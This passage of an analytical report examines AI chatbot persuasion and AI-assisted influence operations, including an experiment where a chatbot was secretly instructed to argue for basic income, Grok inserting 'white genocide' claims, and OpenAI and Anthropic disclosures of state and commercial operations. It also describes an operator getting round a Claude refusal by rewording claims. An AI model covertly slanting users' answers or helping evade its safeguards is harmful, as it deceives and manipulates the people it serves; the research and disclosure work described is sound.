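Training might teach people more about the tactics. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a language model in training, and an AI was then less able to persuade them across three scenarios. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* reports that a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found one consistently effective remedy, which was to give people relevant facts and context before they saw misleading content. This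 fits the result for warnings, but somebody has to know in advance which falsehoods are coming, and a slanted but accurate answer may contain no falsehood to prepare for.

### Objecting without resisting

People can disapprove of an attempt to influence them and still give in to it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and adapted its arguments to them. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations where it had the measurements and in 12 of the 46 where it did not.

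Halfway through, the researchers told participants what the headset could do. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions did not clearly move less. This is weak evidence because the study had only 24 people, and because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings. Wei and colleagues note that in earlier studies, too, disclosure changed how people judged AI content more readily than what they chose or shared.

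Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured disapproval on a larger scale, asking 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about a political issue they cared about. The campaign meant either to inform or to persuade them, and used either a human or a chatbot. In both countries, people found openly persuasive contact less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They objected to chatbots in much the same way, but were not consistently less willing to talk to one than to a human.

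Nobody in this study talked to a campaign, so it measures objections to a hypothetical situation. Even so, the loss of trust is a kind of penalty, and no court or government has to impose it. But it falls on campaigns that are open about what they are doing. A campaign that passes off its chatbot as a neutral source of information avoids the penalty as long as nobody finds out, so it has a reason to hide its role even where persuasion by chatbot is legal.

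## Does hiding influence make it weaker?

A campaign that hides its role avoids the loss of trust that open persuasion brings, but it may also give up some of its influence. If it gives up enough, even a small chance of punishment could deter it. How much influence it gives up depends on how well AI persuades openly.

### How strong open AI persuasion has become

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference between the chatbots of early 2025 and campaign advertisements in how much they changed people's views on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Newer models have been more persuasive than advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible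 for the lower college fees that state residents pay. These conversations raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

The amount of information a model gives affects persuasion more than tailoring it to the user does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. A conversation changed views 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better prompting raised it by as much as 27 per cent. Personal information about the user added less than a point on a 100-point scale. The most effective prompt was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

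*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did. Four of the debaters were world champions, and all had chosen their topics and researched them in advance. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. Even after 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI, it stayed about four points ahead. Its lead over them disappeared only when the researchers held it to human length and speed, which cut the checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12.

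A chatbot can't make 37 claims about a subject the user never raised without being noticed, so the same power is hard to use secretly. Hiding who is speaking seems to weaken its influence much less. In 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduced itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI, with no measurable difference in how far their views moved. An operator who gets someone into a long argument under a false name can therefore probably use most of AI's persuasive power.

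### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to hide that it is trying to persuade. They built a platform much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their preferences from another AI system. They spent the first four weeks getting used to the platform, partly through paid tasks such as planning trips, and came to trust it slightly more.

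The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into two groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers picked 632 people from this second group to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, and 514 of the 632 answered that survey.

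The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. If a second model flagged a closing paragraph about basic income as forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits easily into talk about money and work. An AI company might also want to promote the policy, since Sam Altman of OpenAI chairs a non-profit that has studied it.

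The table gives effects partly in standard deviations (SD), which measure a change against the normal spread of answers between people.

| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
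| Higher rating for "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Higher rating for bias | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument. The effect of the hidden argument is small and may not exist, because its margin of error just reaches zero and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected it.

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to promote basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. After five weeks it had reached only a third of them, so the researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which nearly doubled the share. Other political subjects would have offered fewer opportunities, because economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations,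 immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

People who did meet the argument moved much less than those who had the open conversation, so the effect wasn't small only because people seldom met it. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an effect of 0.068 SD on the people reached, assuming the instruction did nothing to anyone else. That is less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. Hearing the argument more often didn't increase the effect either. The people whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet their views changed no more.

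Length probably explains much of the rest. When the hidden chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named the topic typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In the debating experiment, AI lost its lead when it had to be brief, even though it could still stick to one subject for about six turns.

Timing also makes the tenfold gap look bigger than it is. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open effect. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because these people were not a random group.

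Open persuasion also fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 after a month, roughly twice the 0.068 for people whom the hidden argument reached. This is only a rough guess, because Velez and colleagues cancelled the follow-up survey that would have shown how long either effect lasted.

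A pilot on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion can work when the conversation is already about the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With half of them, the chatbot followed a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user mentioned them, and steer web searches towards favourable studies. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained after three weeks and almost nothing after nine.

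Nobody told these participants that the chatbot was taking a side, yet the effect was five times that of the hidden argument about basic income. The topics differ, and people may be easier to persuade about social media. Still, the pilot makes it hard to attribute the weak result in the main experiment to secrecy alone. The chatbot was weaker there because it had to wait for an opening and then say very little.

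### What users noticed

Users of the chatbot with the secret instruction did notice something. They rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and about 0.12 points higher for bias. Differences of this size would result if about one person in eight gave a rating one point higher. These users were also slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. All four differences were only just statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions they had asked.

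Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation carries a commercial cost, because it can drive users away once they detect it. If so, customers could penalize manipulation without proving anything or waiting for a government to act. But the evidence is thin. Users' stated willingness to use the platform in future fell, but people often don't do what they tell a survey they will do. Trust in the platform did not measurably fall, and users sent about four fewer messages each over the eight weeks, a difference well within the margin of error.

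The lack of a drop in use doesn't prove the drawback is imaginary, either. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so even someone who had begun to dislike the chatbot had a reason to keep using it. A paying customer with several rival chatbots to choose from might leave sooner.

A company would also have trouble detecting such a penalty. The researchers could detect it because they had a comparison group, but a company that gave all its users the same slant would see, at most, slightly worse ratings that could have many causes. A vague feeling that a product is biased may lose the company some customers, but it gives a regulator nothing to investigate. The commercial penalty therefore falls mainly on companies that value their users' goodwill and test for its loss, and it would not deter a foreign state that had secretly tampered with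 someone else's chatbot.

Stronger open persuasion would probably make replies less popular and the influence easier to notice. The researchers took real messages from users and generated new replies to them under the openly persuasive instruction. A program that predicts which replies people will like scored the hidden version higher in 67 per cent of pairs. The open conversation also got far higher ratings for bias and for trying to persuade, as the table shows.

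Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a crude example of influence that isn't hidden. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A chatbot that changes the subject like this can reach everyone who uses it, because it doesn't have to wait for a relevant question. But the change of subject was obvious to users, and a *New York Times* column discussed the episode within the month. The episode shows how quickly people notice a chatbot's influence when it is not hidden, but not whether the claims changed anyone's mind about South Africa.

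### How far the result can be stretched

Velez and colleagues tested only one issue, and they expect smaller effects on subjects people already have firm views on. They also paid people to use the platform and added features that created openings. In these respects, influencing people was easier in the experiment than in real life.

In other respects, the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and gave it only through the chatbot's standing instructions, without training the model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues got their largest gains from such training, which included having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. A company could use the same method to pick the most persuasive two sentences, but nobody knows how much it would add to something so short. In the main experiment, the researchers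 also didn't give the chatbot biased sources, which Velez and colleagues think could have a larger effect. Participants had known the platform for only four weeks, and they had agreed to take part in a study whose consent form mildly warned them that they might see persuasive material.

The experiment measured opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), open conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour showed no sign of correlation. A tiny shift in opinion about basic income therefore doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour such as voting.

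A company also cares less about the effect per person than about the total. A hidden instruction can run for every user at once, while an open conversation requires someone willing to have it. If the estimates are accurate, eight weeks of hidden argument across all users would change as many minds about the $1,500 payment as open conversations with about one user in twenty. On the broader measure of attitudes, it would be closer to one in ten.

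Velez and colleagues say that a company would need to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. That holds only if more than this share of users would sit through a political argument with a chatbot, and many might not. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Yet one percentage point is a small gain unless the election is close, and the true effect may be zero.

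### When the user asks for advice

Hidden steering looked much stronger in the shopping experiment than in the political one. It raised the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book from 27 to 41 per cent. The likeliest explanation is that shoppers ask for a recommendation, so the chatbot can describe the sponsored novel at length without changing the subject or seeming odd. This is an inference from two very different studies, and no experiment has tested it by varying only whether the user asks. Other differences could matter as much. The shoppers chose among books they mostly didn't know, while the chatbot that argued about basic income usually had to overcome an opinion the user already held. The shoppers also chose on the spot, before the effect could fade.

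Hiding still made the chatbot less persuasive in the shop. When it persuaded without hiding its intent, 61 per cent chose a sponsored book, so the instruction to hide removed about 60 per cent of the extra sales. Whether hiding removes 60 or 90 per cent of the manipulator's gain could determine whether a penalty deters. With the invented gain of 10 and expected penalty of 2.25, a 90 per cent loss leaves a gain of 1, which is less than the penalty, so the manipulator is deterred, while a 60 per cent loss leaves 4, so the manipulator goes ahead.

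A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates is much more like the shopper than like someone who asks about a tax form and gets a remark about basic income. She is already paying attention, and her question justifies a long discussion of both candidates. The chatbot can slant the comparison without adding anything she might find out of place, so the weak result of the stealth experiment gives little reason to think she would be hard to influence.

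Such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when users asked for a voting recommendation in about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude, and about one in 200 conversations concerned elections or voting at all. They add that the people who raise politics are probably the most engaged and so the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for general political talk, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has presumably not decided.

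### Open and covert interventions in elections

States were choosing between open and hidden influence long before chatbots existed. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted 117 attempts by the United States (81) and the Soviet Union or Russia (36) to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. They targeted about one in nine competitive national elections. Nearly two thirds were covert, meaning the average voter did not know about them or did not connect them with the election. Voters could often still see the campaign that the secret money paid for, so most of these cases are closer to covert operations than to unnoticed influence.

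In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, Levin compared results across 698 elections, allowing for economic growth, the incumbent's previous vote and other factors. Open interventions raised the favoured side's vote share by about 5.4 percentage points and covert ones by about 2.3. In the main analysis, the covert effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Levin regards this as strong support for the claim that open interventions work better, but both estimates have wide margins of error. If they are roughly independent, the difference of about three points has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance.

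The more serious problem is that governments did not choose between open and secret help at random. According to Levin, the intervening power asks the party it wants to help how voters would react, and hides its help if they would resent it. In 1969 the United States helped a Thai party secretly because the party insisted on it. American records contain the warning that "A leak would destroy them". In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed for open American support and got it. Open help therefore tends to go where voters will welcome it, and covert help where the foreign power is unpopular, so covert help might do worse even if secrecy itself did not weaken it.

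A simple comparison of open and covert help can be misleading. In ten interventions that combined the two, the side that received both did about 10 points worse than expected. Levin suggests that these parties asked for every kind of help because they were already in trouble. Boris Yeltsin, who won in 1996, was polling at 8 per cent before the Americans started helping him that year.

Levin tried to reduce the selection problem by matching elections that had interventions with similar ones that didn't. Open interventions still had the larger effect, by two to four points. But matching can adjust only for recorded facts, and no dataset covers what party leaders privately told foreign governments about their voters.

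Open interventions can also use tools that hidden ones can't. Before the Yugoslav election of 2000, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. Levin estimates in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* that without American help Milošević's opponent, Vojislav Koštunica, would have been level with him in the first round instead of winning outright. Promises like this and threats have to be public, so some of the advantage of open intervention comes from bargaining and coercion. That part of the advantage is weak evidence on whether a hidden argument is less convincing than an open one.

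The reason for hiding also matters for deterrence. Levin found that when great powers chose between open and covert help, their main worry was a backlash among the voters they hoped to win over. Differences in cost to the intervening power and the likely reaction of its own public rarely decided the choice. In these cases, the great powers hid mostly to avoid resistance, and much less to avoid punishment.

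Covert help sometimes seems to work. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*, which summarises Levin's research, treats Donald Trump's 2016 victory as an unusual case in which covert interference swung enough votes to decide the result. The survey of American Twitter users found no meaningful effect from Russian posts, but it did not measure the effect of the leaked emails.

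Operations that nobody discovered are missing from the data, and if they were the most successful ones, covert influence is stronger than it looks. But Levin had unusually good sources. A KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, spent 12 years summarising secret files and then smuggled the summaries to the West, while congressional inquiries and declassified papers revealed many American operations. These sources include failures, such as a Soviet attempt to influence the Indian election of 1977, as well as successes. Exposure does not explain why covert help looked weak either, because removing the few covert operations that became public before polling day barely changed the results.

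Levin ended the original count in 2000 to give evidence about later operations time to emerge. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the count to 2014 and rechecks the earlier years for operations the first search missed. The new version contains 37.4 per cent more cases.

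## Can outsiders find and attribute AI-assisted influence operations?

Levin learned of many covert interventions from archives and inquiries that opened years after the elections. Investigators can now sometimes study an influence operation while it is still running, because its operators use a commercial AI model for part of their work and the company that owns the model can see what they type. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The operators of both groups had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports.

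### A research centre run from Russia

The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", worked through an organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist, but it had real local employees. They carried out research in good faith, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians, and wrote most of what the centre published. A search for AI-written text would therefore have found little, and employees who didn't know about the sponsor couldn't have revealed it to a journalist.

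The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the recordings. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. The other appeared in May 2026, during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. Two months earlier, fact-checkers at Lupa Media had reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

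Some of the deception took place offline. The operatives impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

People in Ecuador and Bolivia had caught individual fakes months before OpenAI's announcement. They did not know who was behind the fakes, and may have had no reason to think they were connected. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously attributed these campaigns to Russia.

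The operators supplied much of the missing evidence themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with its models. But the reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre, a front organisation with real staff, because an observer or a junior employee would be unlikely to set its wages. Neither Johnson nor Antoniuk explains what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts.

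OpenAI attributed the operation to people in Russia, but not to any agency. The operators wrote mostly in Russian and appeared to be based there. They connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They asked about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly taken over his old network. The questions are weak evidence that the operators worked for Politology, because people may ask a chatbot about a rival or a possible client as readily as about their employer.

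OpenAI also could not identify the superior who received the reports. The operators claimed in them that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate their success to a superior. The fact-checks and denials are better evidence, because the operators didn't write them.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and used them to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and medium-sized publications on international affairs and the Middle East. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the longer pieces, to write the pitches and to report on their work internally. They also had it write comments for social media in bulk, but few people liked or answered these.

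The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operation lasted at least 15 months and was still placing articles around the time OpenAI exposed it. Publishing in real outlets gave the invented writers credibility that anonymous accounts would have lacked, and one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. An editor might have uncovered the fraud by asking to meet a contributor in person, but editors of small publications often work with freelancers they never meet.

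The drafts, pitches and internal reports in ChatGPT connected the seven names to one group of users. The users wrote mainly in Persian, and their accounts seemed to originate in Iran, although they too used VPNs. OpenAI thought the activity looked like "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", but did not say who the people were or whom they worked for. If a client did pay for the articles, the operators' location doesn't identify the client, or even the client's country.

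Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not name any of the outlets. This may have spared some deceived editors embarrassment, but it means that readers of the articles cannot learn from OpenAI that the authors were invented.

### What a rating of four or five means

OpenAI rates the impact of operations from one to six, and few rise above one or two. It gave Bogus Bylines a four and Dark Clark a five, its highest rating so far. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains the similar scale that Anthropic uses, the Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms but doesn't spread into real communities. In Category Three, it appears on several platforms and some other channels carry it. Higher categories require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

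The Iranian operation received a rating of four because its articles reached real news outlets, though many drew little reaction. Johnson links the two high ratings to signs that the operations had reached mainstream audiences, including fact-checks and official denials. Dark Clark had provoked several such responses.

These ratings measure how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. The Bolivian denial shows that officials took the story about the water seriously, but not how many people in La Paz filled their bathtubs. The denial may also have stopped some people from believing the story, which makes it an odd thing to count as success. More importantly, the scale depends on visible reactions, so investigators would have nothing to rate if a slanted chatbot changed a hundred thousand votes in private conversations and nobody complained.

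### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

Technical evidence consists of the traces that computers and accounts leave behind. Anthropic used it to trace a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Their domains were registered from France within a ten-week period, and their shared hosting led back to a single operator's account.

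Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work. In OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Behaviour also helped expose the French network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

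Contextual evidence comes from what the operators want and seem to know. In another case, OpenAI found users generating comments and images that criticised American tariffs. The users told the model to include President Trump but leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping, an instruction a neutral critic of tariffs would be unlikely to give.

Each kind of evidence can mislead. A VPN makes a user seem to be somewhere else, and activity during office hours fits anyone in the same time zone. Contextual evidence, such as the choice of target, fits anyone with the same interests. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, for example, the users asked for insults aimed at the Chinese dissident Li Ying, whom a person associated with Chinese law enforcement had harassed in an earlier case. The two cases may have had the same sponsor, or Li may have several enemies. An operator who knows that investigators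 look for such clues could also plant false ones, as Soviet theorists of reflexive control would have advised. Attribution is therefore much stronger when different kinds of evidence agree.

Different organisations hold the evidence, as the table shows.

| Holder | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Connection and account records | Timing and pattern of prompts | Drafts, plans and internal reports |
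| Social media platform | Registration and login records | Coordinated posting | Posts and messages |
| Government | Intercepted traffic, seized servers | Surveillance of suspects | Informants and secret documents |
| Outside researcher | Domain and hosting records | Public posting times | Published content, leaks, interviews |

A model provider often sees an operation while the operators are still building it, but Anthropic says it cannot see what happens after the operation goes live. A social media company usually sees the operation only once the posts are circulating. An intelligence service may be able to see both stages and the sponsor, but its government may prefer not to name a culprit, for the political reasons that Hedling and Ördén describe. Researchers outside these institutions have the fewest reasons to stay silent, although they also have the least access.

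### How far Anthropic got

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations. The nine include the cases DiResta describes, in which Iranian propagandists and a former Sputnik Moldova editor used Claude.

| Operation | First lead | Whom Anthropic identified | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Outside tip | Politology | 4 |
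| Network of fake news sites | Own investigation | LKM Company, but not its clients | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Own detection | A technology company in Istanbul | 2 |
| Russian state media production | Own detection | Staff and contractors of Sputnik, RT and other outlets | None given |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | Own investigation | Three state propaganda institutions | 3 |
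| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Own investigation | One person, with no proven link to a party | 3 |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Own investigation | People linked to the exiled opposition group MEK | 2 |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | A marketer, but no sponsor | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Own investigation | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |

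Anthropic attributed seven of the nine cases to a named organisation or government, so attribution can be more specific than a country. As with Dark Clark, the operators' own words helped a great deal. The Iranian operators hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. Some of their documents also carried the institution's branding in the footer.

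In the Emirati case, the operator gave Claude a standing document that stated the mission to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and named senior officials who were to receive the work. The operation managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. Internal reports described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". An outsider who heard one of the speeches could have suspected a sponsor, but would have had trouble proving it. The instructions to Claude are far better evidence because they record the intention to hide the sponsor.

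Operators who work hard to hide their activities most likely reveal them to an American company's chatbot because it is convenient. Someone who has to write a weekly report in good official prose is tempted to use the best tool for it, and may think of a chatbot as a word processor. Maschmeyer's argument about subversion applies here, because the operators depend on a system someone else owns, and the owner can catch them.

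Influence operations are harder to attribute when clients can hire someone else to run them. Anthropic found that LKM's network took different sides for different audiences, sometimes rewriting the same story in opposite directions. The network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically supporting its government. This coverage suggested a client with a stake in the conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who had paid and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. If a defender punishes only the agency that ran an operation, the client can hire another one.

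### What researchers without access can find

The Central African case began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. The project reported that the group had created and funded the radio station Lengo Songo in 2017. Its tip led Anthropic to an account in Bangui, the capital, where a Russian speaker was using Claude to produce the station's pro-Russian material, forge government documents and score employees on their articles. The project also independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then connected the user to Politology, which had also interested the operators of Dark Clark. Anthropic could go further than OpenAI did, probably in part because people who knew the station had already done much of the investigating.

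Outside researchers can also benefit from operators' mistakes. The company Graphika studies online networks, and its *Ordinary Outrage* describes one made up of AI-generated personas that posed as ordinary people, including Arab immigrants and Americans living near the southern border. Some of the profiles accidentally posted the prompts that had produced their replies, which let Graphika see some of what a model provider sees all the time. But researchers can't rely on such mistakes, because an operator can correct them once somebody publishes them.

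Simple checks could have raised the alarm about the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, but according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, none of them had ever heard of it. An email to any of them would have revealed this. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* adds that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the site were copied from elsewhere, which anyone could have found with a search engine.

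Neither discovery identifies a sponsor. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that accounts originating in Russia had been using ChatGPT to promote the institute. The website had been registered about 18 months earlier, in February 2025. But OpenAI also saw only part of the operation, because the operators had not used its models to generate the site's text. To understand the operation, investigators needed both the public evidence about the website and OpenAI's private evidence that the accounts originated in Russia.

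### The operations nobody found

These cases show that outsiders can sometimes detect and attribute AI-assisted operations, but not how often. In the condition for deterrence, the chance of attribution applies only to detected operations, so known cases give some idea of it. The chance of detection also depends on how many operations nobody found, so nine exposed operations could be nine out of ten or nine out of a thousand.

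Even the estimate of how often operations are attributed is probably too high. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and companies have good reason to publish investigations that reached a clear answer. Operators who tell a chatbot where they work are also easier to catch and identify. If more careful operators escape both detection and attribution, the published cases overrepresent careless ones.

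It is also hard to generalise from the effects of known operations. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that some AI-assisted operations mass-produce low-quality content and get very little visible engagement. Anthropic says much the same about most of the content it found, but it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low ratings. Some undetected operations may have been too small to notice and others good enough to pass for ordinary opinion, but nobody knows the proportion of each.

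To estimate roughly how many operations exist, investigators would need to compare two independent samples, as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one company finds 20 operations and another independently finds 12, 4 of which the first also found. The first company has therefore found a third of the second company's operations, which suggests that it finds about a third of all operations. The total would then be about 60, of which the two companies together have found 28.

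The method works only if the companies search independently and every operation has a similar chance of being caught, and neither is true here. Companies share tips, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Operators also choose different tools, so some are more likely to be caught than others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. This shows that some actors move between models, which gives both companies a chance to find them. The estimate would miss operators who use neither company's models.

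### When operators run the model themselves

An operator can avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company then receives the prompts, so investigators lose access to the drafts, internal reports and account records, and they can't stop the operation by banning its accounts. A commercial model may also refuse a request, as Claude did when the operator in Bangui wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Someone who runs an open-weight model can train it to refuse less.

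Providers' reports can't show how common this already is, because they cover only the users the providers can see. OpenAI found a group of phishing and malware operators using ChatGPT to research what they could automate with the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that is weak evidence about influence operations. The operators of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines mostly wanted help with reports and articles, and a weaker model would probably have been enough. Publishing how investigators caught them may encourage others to switch models, but it also helps other companies recognise similar activity.

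An operation that runs its model privately still has to publish its posts and host its websites, and the Social Research Center would still have had employees who might compare notes. OpenAI said that both of its October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Investigators exposed operations of that kind before model providers could help them, and they could still use the same methods. But without a provider's help, they would again have to infer the sponsor from the outside, and they might find the fakes without discovering that a single group had made them.

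All of this assumes that the company with the logs is not involved in the operation. A company that slants its own chatbot does not need fake journalists, a front organisation or accounts on another company's platform, so the methods that exposed Dark Clark would find very little.

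## Does better attribution or punishment deter the next operation?

Exposing an operation deters the next one only if the next operator expects to suffer for it. The basic condition for deterrence treats the chances of attribution and response as fixed, but a government's readiness to blame one suspect depends on what it thinks of the others. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model the consequences mathematically. They focus on cyberattacks, but note that the same problem arises in other settings with several suspects, such as counterinsurgency and pollution.

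### A defender with several suspects

Their game has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a signal representing everything she has learned about the source of any attack, such as the location of the servers and the style of the malicious code. The signal may point strongly or weakly to someone, or it may show nothing unusual, in which case she punishes nobody. Otherwise she can retaliate against one suspect, several or none.

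An attacker gains something from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender loses from the attack itself. Retaliating brings her some benefit, though never enough to make up for the attack, and costs her 1 if the suspect is innocent. Each player knows its own gains but can only guess at the others'. Two rules follow:

- An attacker attacks if *gain > chance of punishment if he attacks − chance of punishment if he does not*.
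- The defender retaliates against a suspect if *benefit of retaliating > chance that he is innocent*.

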